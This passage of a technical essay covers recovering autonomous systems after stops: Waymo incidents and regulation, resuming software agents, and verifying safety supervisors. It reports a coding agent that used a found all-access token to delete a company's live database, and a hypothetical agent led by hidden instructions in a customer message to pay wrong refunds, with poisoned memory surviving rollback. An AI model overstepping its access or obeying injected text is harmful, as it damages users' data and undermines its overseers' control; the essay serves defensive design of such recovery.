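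Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Rides resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

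Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The queue calculation supports that view. Waiting for an answer is reasonable for a single car and becomes a problem only when hundreds of cars wait at the same time.

According to the filing, 829 cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and there were 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes,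 such as ordinary congestion.

The number of stops does not measure how long the cars blocked the road. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the blockages lasted or to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the queue calculation with Waymo's real numbers.

At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. This second queue probably made the first one worse, because the callers knew which cars were in the way and Waymo needed that information to decide which to move first.

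Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request fewer confirmations. At the hearing, it described further training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. Marking the region is probably the most effective of these changes because it reduces the number of requests per car, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. How much that matters depends on how often the assistants had been answering "no", which Waymo did not report in either of its accounts.

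Smith objects to the stops themselves. Under the usual classification, a level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3. A car that could always get out of traffic before asking for help would meet this objection, and a long queue for help would then do much less harm.

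### Dead batteries and flooded streets

The changes made after the power cut helped little on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how some ran out of battery while idling and stopped in the road. Waymo's staff and the local authorities needed several hours to remove them.

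Many people in the area also lost phone service. In *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), Koopman says that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once. Waymo was only one cause of the gridlock. In *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, Barmann (2026) also mentions an unexpectedly large crowd, much of which had come by car. The Golden Gate Bridge was also closed.

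A car with an empty battery cannot resume driving even if it has permission, and needs a tow truck. Like the hovering drone described earlier, a car idling in traffic has limited time to recover. The company could send cars with a low charge out of the area first, or keep them away from the event altogether. Manual overrides that let first responders move a car are another safeguard, but San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that the overrides had reportedly not worked as designed that night.

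Waymo acted earlier when storms came in November. On 18 November it reduced its fleet before the rain, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Some cars still got stuck on flooded streets, one of them blocking an intersection, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. Before the next storm, it announced a pause of its whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and exceptionally high tides, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports.

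A pause like this cancels some rides that would have gone well, but it keeps the cars parked where they block nobody and prevents requests from piling up. Deciding when to resume service is also fairly easy because floodwater, unlike a software fault, drains away on its own, and anyone can check whether a street is dry.

### A freeway remedy that did not hold

Waymo stopped its freeway service in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger described a car that "blasted through cones" and swerved around trucks. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In its recall report, Waymo described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. The remedy was a software update.

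The cars began to return in late July, first in Phoenix, and the company planned to follow in Los Angeles and the Bay Area within days. Little public evidence supported the return. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its updates were "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones", with better scene recognition and routing. This describes what the engineers had changed, but not how often the updated cars still made the mistake.

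Ruling out a rare mistake takes many test drives. If the old software entered one in every 1,000 closures it came to, 100 test drives past closures would produce no entries about 90% of the time, even if the update had fixed nothing. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 passes without an entry. Starting in Phoenix limited the number of cars at risk, but a few days there were very unlikely to reveal a fault this rare.

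On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police weave across all the lanes to slow the cars behind them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban applies to the permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo also suspended its freeway service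 in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Two more recalls followed on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The freeway recall covers 4,488 cars and was issued after cars entered closed lanes 11 times, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). The table compares the problems that led to the November measures with the purpose of the summer's update.

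| Problem | Should the summer's update have covered it? |
|---|---|
| Three cars enter a construction closure on Route 101 | Yes |
| 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | Yes, at least where construction had closed the lane |
| A car tries to pass a police traffic break | Probably not |
| A car collides after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | No |

The Route 101 incident is the clearest evidence that the remedy did not fully work, because the update was meant to prevent the same mistake. The update may still have made the cars enter closures less often, but checking that would require knowing how many closures they passed before and after the update.

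The traffic break is harder to classify. Barmann says the update covers emergency road closures as well as construction, but a traffic break has no cones and no closed lane, so software that recognised every construction site could still fail in one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers finding the manoeuvre confusing when new to California, but slowing down anyway because a police car was swerving ahead with its lights on.

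In the collision at the intersection, the car ended its stop too soon. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. These accounts suggest that the car treated losing sight of the officer as permission to go. A floor scanner gives the same false all-clear when it loses a worker behind the welder. A latched stop would prevent this by holding the car until somebody waved it on. Waymo completed its update for this problem on 6 November.

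Another of Waymo's remedies is in doubt. In November, the federal road safety agency NHTSA began examining whether the software update from late 2025 had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

### The company's record and the regulators' findings

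Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed freeway lanes.

These figures and the DMV's finding can both be right. The crash rates are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and very few of those miles are in closed freeway lanes. A car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be dangerous where people are working on foot in the road. The absence of collisions in the 11 entries is also weak evidence, because if one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing none.

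The safety record matters for how far a ban should go. If Waymo's figures are accurate, some passengers who lose their robotaxi will travel in a car that is more likely to crash. That is a good reason to restrict only the kind of driving in which the fault occurs. The DMV's order roughly does this by keeping the cars off freeways but allowing them on other streets.

### What regulators want before the cars return

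Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the freeway. This requirement is sensibly broader than the aim of the summer's update, because a check limited to construction sites would have missed the traffic break. But the published condition includes no threshold for reliability. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can prevent mistakes while it collects evidence.

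Waymo imposed the May pause itself and ended it when it considered the software ready, but in California it now needs the DMV's agreement to resume service. The failure of the earlier remedy is a good reason to require this, just as a forklift that keeps stopping should eventually wait for a technician. In the other three areas the pause is voluntary, so Waymo can presumably end it without a similar review.

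A company that loses its permits altogether may need two agencies to approve its return. In January 2026, the Public Utilities Commission asked whether its staff should be able to reinstate a suspended permit once the DMV had done so and the company had shown how it resolved the problem. Waymo supported giving staff this power and wanted a formal filing only in unusual cases. A second full review would add little but delay if the commission only reread the DMV's evidence. It would be more useful if it covered something different, such as how quickly the company can answer hundreds of requests at once.

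Mayor Lurie has asked the state for proof of this kind. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he wants companies to show that their systems can handle large-scale incidents and that first responders have an override that works. Smith also calls for emergency plans that account for lost communications and overwhelmed assistants. Tests of individual cars cannot provide this proof, because the queue for help could still fail even if every car passed. A company could instead hold a drill in which several hundred parked cars request help within a few minutes, some over a poor connection, and measure how long the last one waits.

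The DMV has given no date for a decision on the freeways. In late November, Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, and its driverless service remained off freeways across the country.

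## Resuming software agents after they have been stopped

A software agent uses a language model to decide what to do and acts through tools such as a database, a mail account or a payment service. Towing away a stranded robotaxi clears the street, but stopping a software agent leaves its sent emails, changed records and completed payments in place. The agent's memory may still contain the mistake or malicious text that caused the trouble. The agent may also still hold passwords or access tokens, so restarting it can give it back all the access it had before.

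### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software mainly for car rental firms. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the deletion took about nine seconds. Nobody could realistically have stopped the agent in time, and stopping it afterwards would not have restored the data.

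In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and used an access token it had found on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but the agent used an older interface that deleted immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable.

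PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. In the meantime, PocketOS's founder spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface, so people can now reverse an action that used to be permanent.

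### The order of a recovery

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds, and hidden instructions in a customer's message make the agent refund the wrong orders. Once somebody notices, the recovery runs as follows:

1. Freeze the agent and everything it has set in motion, such as queued emails and scheduled payments. Suspend its credentials.
2. List the side effects, using the payment service's and mail server's own records.
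3. Undo or compensate. Restore the order records, reclaim the refunds and write to anyone who received a false message.
4. Restore a clean checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's state from before it read the message.
5. Renew permissions by cancelling the old credentials and issuing new ones.
6. Resume with narrower rights. The agent may draft refunds, but a person releases them.
7. Widen the rights in stages as the agent's work passes inspection.

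The side effects have to be listed before the agent is restored from a checkpoint, because restoring it erases its memory of what it did. The freeze may also have to cover other agents that use the same records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that if several agents' actions are interleaved, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

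### Finding out whether an action went through

If a request to another service fails, software commonly waits before trying again and doubles the wait after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and then 8. Ten waits on this schedule take about 17 minutes. A program that retried every second would send about a thousand requests in that time to a service that may already be overloaded. Programmers usually add a random amount to each wait so that programs whose requests failed at the same time do not all retry at once.

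Growing delays between retries protect the service, but the agent still cannot tell whether its first request worked. For example, a payment service may charge a customer's card but lose the connection before confirming the charge. The agent receives only an error, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on 12 simulated office jobs, such as renewing a subscription or wiring money. Each trial ran twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Of the trials that succeeded normally, only 46.7% also succeeded when the confirmation was lost. Agents that blindly retried up to three times, with growing delays, repeated the action in 53% of their trials.

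One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a request is repeated, so the service can recognise and ignore the repeat. Another is to check whether the action went through before retrying. Sah and colleagues compared these methods on four multi-step jobs, using the newer commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table gives the success rate among trials that succeeded without a fault.

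| Method | Fault before the action | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry blindly | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with a key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Any method of resuming an agent works if it was stopped before it had done anything. Resuming is hardest when the agent was stopped partway through an action. Checking the state of the work rescued only one of the four jobs, because in the others the agent could not see the half-finished state properly or had no way to repair it.

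Keys helped so little because only three of the 12 jobs in the full test used a simulated service that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, the commercial models' success rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and the repeated actions disappeared. For this fault, changing the services helped far more than using a newer model.

### Undoing and compensating

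Sah and colleagues classify actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An agent can restore an edited file exactly if it kept the old version. It cannot unsend a message that somebody has read, although a correction may limit the harm. A refund is a second payment rather than a reversal of the first, and it may fail if the recipient has closed the account or refuses to return the money.

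Database engineers have a standard method for compensation called the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. It divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the method to agents by having the software run the compensating actions in reverse order after a failure and then plan again. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but cannot get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

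Some actions cannot be adequately compensated for, so the designer has to deal with them before the agent runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* classifies every action in advance and requires explicit authorisation for those that cannot be compensated for. Delaying an action is often an easier safeguard. For example, an email held in an outbox for ten minutes can still be cancelled during that time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that holding external actions in a buffer for checks reduced irreversible mistakes.

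### Undo and retry in cloud repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested how much undo helps a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Before each repair attempt, the software records the state of the service. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software compares the severity of the fault before and after. Severity is

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. If μ is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the software undoes them in reverse order. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during the repair but ends at 9, so the repair stands. In another it goes from 15 to 30, and the software restores the state with severity 15.

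This works only if every command has an undo. The software rejects commands that lack one or replaces them with safer versions, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent make changes at a time.

The agents solved nine of 13 simulated faults when they could undo a failed attempt and try again. They solved three when they could retry but had to start from whatever the last attempt had left behind, and two when they had only one attempt. Retrying therefore helped little without undo. Using both took an average of 812 seconds per fault, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

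Thirteen faults is a small sample, and the agents used GPT-4o, now an old model. A newer one would probably solve more faults at the first attempt, leaving less for undo to add. In eight problems from a second test set, the agents removed the simulated fault simply by restarting the affected component. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work for lasting faults such as a wrong setting. The severity score also covers only what the monitors measure, so a repair that cleared the alerts by discarding customers' data might pass.

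### Restoring a clean checkpoint

An agent's context is the language model's current input, including its instructions, its earlier steps and their results. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe software that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and files at every decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software then restores that checkpoint and adds the note. The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

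| What the software restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent simply carries on | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with the note | 87.8% |
| Context only, with the note | 43.9% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than carrying on, presumably because the agent no longer remembered the changes it had made. Without the note, the agent was more likely to repeat the same mistake. But if malicious text caused the problem, a note written by the affected agent could carry that text into the clean context, so a person should write it instead.

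The checkpoint must also predate the contamination, which may have happened long before the damage. If the shop's agent read the malicious message on Monday and paid the first wrong refund on Thursday, restoring Wednesday's checkpoint would also restore the contamination.

Many agents also have long-term memory that carries over between tasks. If the software restores only the context, a poisoned entry in that memory survives. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore says a complete rollback must clean up the session history, the long-term memory and any leftover state on the server that runs the model. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability". Most of the systems it covers cannot trace which decisions relied on a bad entry, so nobody can tell which decisions need repair.

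### Repeated payments and leftover permissions

Restoring a checkpoint can cause damage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank and then restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent paid again in all ten trials, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The language model made up a new reference number each time, so the bank did not recognise the duplicate. An ordinary program would have repeated the original number. The software around the model should therefore generate the number and keep it outside the checkpoint.

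Permissions can come back in the same way. If an agent uses a manager's single-use approval for a deletion and is later restored, it may hold the approval again with no memory of having used it. In the tests, both attempts to reuse an approval worked when the server checked only that it was genuine, but all attempts failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. The service that accepts a credential therefore has to cancel it, because removing it from the agent's memory is not enough. Cancelling it also disables any copies, such as the token on the PocketOS user's computer.

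Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After the agent is restored, a request that matches a logged action would return the earlier result without repeating the action, and a request that differs would need explicit approval. They had not yet built this. Their design uses a second language model to judge whether two requests match, and that model could also be wrong.

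### Trial requests and wider rights

Distributed computing has a device for resuming service gradually, called a circuit breaker. It is software that sits between a program and a service it depends on, and it has three states:

- Closed: requests pass through normally, as current does in a closed electrical circuit. If too many fail within a set time, the breaker opens.
- Open: the breaker rejects every request at once, which gives the service time to recover. After a set wait, it becomes half-open.
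- Half-open: the breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes and normal service resumes. If they fail, it opens again, often for longer.

A few successful trials can leave an occasional fault undetected, as with Waymo's test drives past road closures. A service that still fails one request in five will pass three trials in a row 51% of the time.

The same design can govern the agent itself. While the breaker is half-open, the agent gets a few tasks and a person checks the results. A trial refund by the shop's agent would be a real payment, so the agent should begin by only drafting refunds. Good drafts do not show that the agent handles live payments correctly, so each wider set of rights needs its own trials, perhaps starting with refunds under a small limit. The trials should also include the original malicious message, with the payment tool disconnected, because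 an agent that handles ordinary messages well may still be vulnerable to it. As with physical machines, after a set number of failed attempts the agent should stay stopped until a person resets it.

Someone also needs the authority to narrow the agent's rights again if a trial goes badly. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for this authority in the published safety rules of leading AI developers. They found a named role that could expand an agent's use inside the company, but none that could reduce it. Companies may have such a role without publishing it.

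### Recovery as a decision of the surrounding system

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to go back and how far. That is reasonable for an agent stuck on a programming task, but an agent following malicious instructions is a poor judge of whether it has recovered.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, take this decision away from the agent, which acts in the physical world, usually through a robot. In their design, the agent only proposes actions. Separate software checks each proposal against written rules, monitors the action while it runs and chooses the response if something goes wrong, which makes recovery "a governance decision". The software can allow a limited number of retries, return the robot to an earlier safe state, switch to a less risky mode, stop the task for replanning or hand over to a person. The choice depends on the failure, the risk and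 the setting. For example, a robot in simulation may retry a failed grasp, but a real robot holding something fragile may have to pause until a person confirms.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) divides the work similarly for cloud services. An agent proposes a repair using seven permitted kinds of operation, and a small trusted program checks the proposal before anything runs. If the program rejects it, it returns the reason, and the agent has up to three attempts. Safety therefore does not depend on the agent's judgement, although a poor proposal can waste time.

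Qin and colleagues tested their design in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. Recovery succeeded in 90.7% of cases, and the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%. The software detected 61.3% of the violations that arose while an action was running, but this rate largely reflects the 60% average that the researchers had set for the simulated detectors. A real robot with worse detectors would carry on unsafely more often, because the software cannot start a recovery from a failure it has not detected.

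## Testing and proving that the recovery works

A recovery has to meet two requirements. The system must stay safe all the way back to normal operation, and it must get back whenever it should. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment":

Safety: G safe

Liveness: G((mitigated and FG clear) → F task)

The liveness formula requires the task to resume if the safety measures are in force and the hazard eventually goes away for good. It includes the hazard condition because a robot arm should not restart while a worker is still in the cell.

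A rover that stops permanently at its first obstacle, or a robot arm that stops permanently for the first worker, meets only the safety requirement.

No test of finite length can refute the liveness formula, because an arm that is still stopped after an hour might restart a minute later. Testers therefore need a deadline, such as a restart within 30 seconds of the cell becoming clear.

### Proving that a drone can get control back

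At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, developed proof rules for both requirements and applied them to drones. To prove that a system with a return is safe, the designer has to show four things:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the task controller may run or the safety controller can take over.
2. Whatever the task controller does before the next check, the system stays safe, and the safety controller can take over if the check fails.
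3. The safety controller keeps the system safe for as long as it is in charge.
4. Whenever the return condition holds, the condition for running the task controller also holds.

The last item is essentially the minimum requirement for a return condition described earlier.

In one example, two drones fly towards each other between tall buildings. The safety controller moves one of them sideways, and control returns once the other drone is more than a distance D behind it. The task controller may stay in charge while the gap ahead is greater than

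D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where V is the top speed of each drone, τ the longest time between checks and A the sideways acceleration. If D is 8 metres, V is 10 metres per second, τ is half a second and A is 4 metres per second squared, the sidestep takes 2 seconds and the gap must be at least 58 metres.

Slagel and colleagues use a "regain" rule to show that at least one possible run of the system returns to a state where the task controller may take over. This is weaker than liveness, because a safety controller that sometimes passed the other drone and sometimes hovered in front of it forever would still satisfy the rule. Slagel and colleagues expect that a logic covering whole runs, instead of only their end states, would allow a stronger version.

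### Generating a supervisor for the welding cell

A factory cell with several hazards has too many combinations to work through by hand. Gleirscher and Calinescu had software generate and check the supervisor for their welding cell:

1. They modelled each hazard as an automaton with the three phases described earlier, which gives up to 3ⁿ combinations for n hazards.
2. They wrote the possible safety responses and resumptions as guarded commands. Each has a condition and an action, such as "if the hazard is mitigated and nobody is in the guarded area, change the notification to 'ok'".
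3. They scored the options. Stopping the robot because somebody is close to the welder, for example, scored 10 for disruption, 2 for nuisance and 1 for effort.
4. A program called PRISM combined these commands with a model of the robot, the welder and the operator. It then searched for a policy, which fixes the command to use in each state, by criteria such as risk, nuisance and productivity.

PRISM is a model checker, which means that it works through the states a model can reach and tests whether a formula holds. The properties to check included these:

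| Question | Desired answer |
|---|---|
| Can the hazard occur at all? | Yes, or the other checks would prove nothing |
| Can the cell get stuck before the work is finished? | No |
| Can the cell finish its work after the hazard has occurred? | Yes |
| Does every active hazard eventually become mitigated and then inactive? | Yes |
| Is the chance of avoiding every accident above a set limit? | Yes |

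The largest model covered four hazards and three kinds of accident, each represented by an automaton with three phases. The seven automata have 2,187 possible combinations of phases, but rules about which events can occur together reduced these to 122. With the positions and activities of the people and machines included, the model had 21,670 states, compared with 322 for a single hazard. Each search took less than a minute.

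Gleirscher and Calinescu then calculated the chance of avoiding an accident after the supervisor had sensed a hazard. When the search rewarded only the supervisor's actions, the chance was 100% in the largest model. When it rewarded productivity, the chance averaged 72% and was zero in the worst case, because the robot's rewards conflicted with the supervisor's. These figures do not show whether the cell resumed work. The formula counts a mitigated hazard as safe, so a cell that stopped permanently could also score 100%.

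In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues also used probabilistic model checking to generate a safety controller, this one for a mobile robot that works alongside a person.

### A resumption command that cannot run

The 2020 paper prints part of the generated code for the hazard of an operator close to the welder. In plain words, the commands are:

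1. If the hazard is active and the mode is "normal", change the mode to "stopped".
2. If the hazard is active, tell the operator to leave.
3. If the operator has received this message and is no longer close to the welder, mark the hazard as mitigated.
4. If the operator has left the guarded area, change the notification to "ok".
5. If the hazard is mitigated, the notification is "ok" and the mode is "normal", set the mode to "normal" and continue to the next command.
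6. Resume work and mark the hazard as inactive.

The fifth command cannot run after a stop, because the mode is then "stopped" and the command requires "normal". The robot therefore stays stopped even after the operator leaves and the notification changes to "ok". No safety check would detect this liveness fault.

Checking whether the cell *can* finish its work might not reveal the fault either. The printed commands don't require the stop to come before the message to the operator. In a run that skips the stop, the mode is still "normal", so the fifth command works and the cell finishes. One such run is enough for the answer to be yes, so the check has to cover every run.

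The property being checked also has to cover every moment. The paper's liveness formula begins with AF, which only requires the statement after it to hold at some point in every run. That statement has the form "if the hazard is active, then it will be dealt with", which is true at the start because no hazard is active yet, so the formula would pass even if the cell never resumed. *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) uses AG instead, which requires the statement to hold at every moment of every run.

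The complete model probably did not contain the fault. The later paper describes an algorithm that generates a resumption command for every safety mode, so the command for "stopped" may just be missing from the printed excerpt. The 2020 paper also describes a policy in which the cell resumes after a protective stop and finishes its work. But an engineer who copied only the printed commands could build a cell that never restarts after a stop.

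### Several hazards and a second operator

The 2022 version also covers the case where one hazard ends before the others. The supervisor checks every hazard that is still active or mitigated before it selects a new mode. In one generated command, the hazard at the welder has ended but two others are still in the mitigated phase, so the robot switches to a mode with limited force instead of returning to normal operation.

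Gleirscher and colleagues compared supervisors over 50 steps of the simulated process. In the table, "bench hazard" means that an operator and the robot are using the bench at the same time, and "area hazard" means that an operator is entering the guarded area. Productivity and risk are in the model's own units.

| Response to the bench hazard | Response to the area hazard | Productivity | Risk |
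|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until a person resets the cell | Stop until a person resets the cell | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit the robot's force | Stop until a person resets the cell | 44.75 | 9 |
| Limit the robot's force | Adapt speed to the operator's distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive supervisor achieved 39% higher productivity than the one that always stopped. Limiting force at the bench raised productivity by 7.69 units and risk by 9, while adapting speed in the guarded area raised productivity by another 6.67 units and risk by another 59. The comparison does not isolate the value of an automatic restart, because the more productive supervisors also avoided full stops.

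Gleirscher and colleagues then tested a supervisor in a digital twin, a detailed simulation that can exchange data with the real equipment. In 100 tests, an operator reached across the bench and then walked to the welder, pausing for different lengths of time along the way. The supervisor detected every hazard, and the cell always returned to normal operation. Even if the tests were representative of real use, 100 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

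They also tried a case outside the model's assumptions, in which one operator reached across the bench while another walked to the welder. The supervisor responded only to the first operator, and the welder stayed on with somebody beside it. The model assumed a single operator, who could not be in both places at once. This kind of assumption keeps the number of combinations manageable, but it also removes the dangerous combination from the proof. Designers should therefore test what happens when each such assumption is false.

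### Checking that the code matches the model

Code generated from a correct model can still be wrong if the program that translates the model into code contains errors. Gleirscher and Peleska address this with a complete test suite, meaning that, under stated assumptions, any faulty version of the code will fail at least one test. They generate both the code and a simpler reference model from the chosen policy, and derive the tests from the reference model.

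The tests take the code into each of its control states, try every relevant kind of event there, and then send further events to reveal which state the code is in. These further events matter when testing a return to normal operation, because the supervisor could lift the stop correctly but still record the hazard as mitigated. Its output would look right at that moment, and the mistake might appear only when the next worker walks in.

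If the code passes the tests, it behaves exactly like the reference model, provided it has the same number of control states and the same conditions for each command. Engineers can check both by analysing the code. Gleirscher and Peleska also propose putting deliberate errors into copies of the code. If a copy that behaves differently from the original passes the tests, something is wrong with the tests or the software that runs them.

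Gleirscher, Plecher and Peleska (2022), in *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors*, present a workflow that combines formal design with verification.

A complete test suite does not show that the reference model is right. If the model lacked a resumption command for the "stopped" mode, the code would lack it too and still pass. The test suite also does not show that the computer will run the code on time, which was the problem in SOTER's simulated crashes.

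### Hazard analysis of the resume command

Model checking covers only the dangers that somebody has put into the model. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify the dangers in a system. For each command, the analyst asks how it could cause harm if it is missing, wrong or badly timed. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) uses the results of such an analysis to generate software tests.

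Engineers tend to analyse the stop command carefully, but the resume command needs the same treatment. For the welding cell, an analysis could look like this:

| Resume command | How it could happen | What could go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A trolley left near the welder looks like a person to the range finder | The cell stays idle, and workers may start to bypass the sensor | Leave a trolley there and check that the supervisor calls somebody |
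| Given wrongly | One operator leaves while another is behind the welder | The arm hits the second operator | Put a dummy in each blind spot and request a restart |
| Given too early | The operator has left, but the arm is still carrying out its stop | The two commands conflict, and the arm moves unpredictably | Send the command at every stage of the stop |
| Given too late | A network delay holds up an approval for 20 seconds | Somebody walks back in before the arm starts | Delay the message and check that the supervisor rejects it |

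An approval is based on the state of the cell when it was given, so a command that arrives late may no longer be safe. The approval should therefore expire after a few seconds, and the supervisor should check the sensors again just before the arm moves.

The analyst should also ask what happens if the reset command lasts too long. If a reset button gets stuck down, a badly designed supervisor could restart the arm after every stop without anyone's permission. Requiring a new press after each stop prevents this.

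A missing resume command means only lost production for the welding cell, but it could be dangerous for a hovering drone or the user of an insulin pump.

### Failures after the fallback has taken over

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied failures that occur after an intervention. Their simulated car had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. They gave the car faulty commands that could be safe to drive but would make the mission fail, such as a route that skipped a checkpoint.

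A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri's monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete the mission. If it predicted that the car could not, it replaced the command with a cautious fallback that slowed the car and kept it in its lane. This raised the success rate to 73% over 108 runs.

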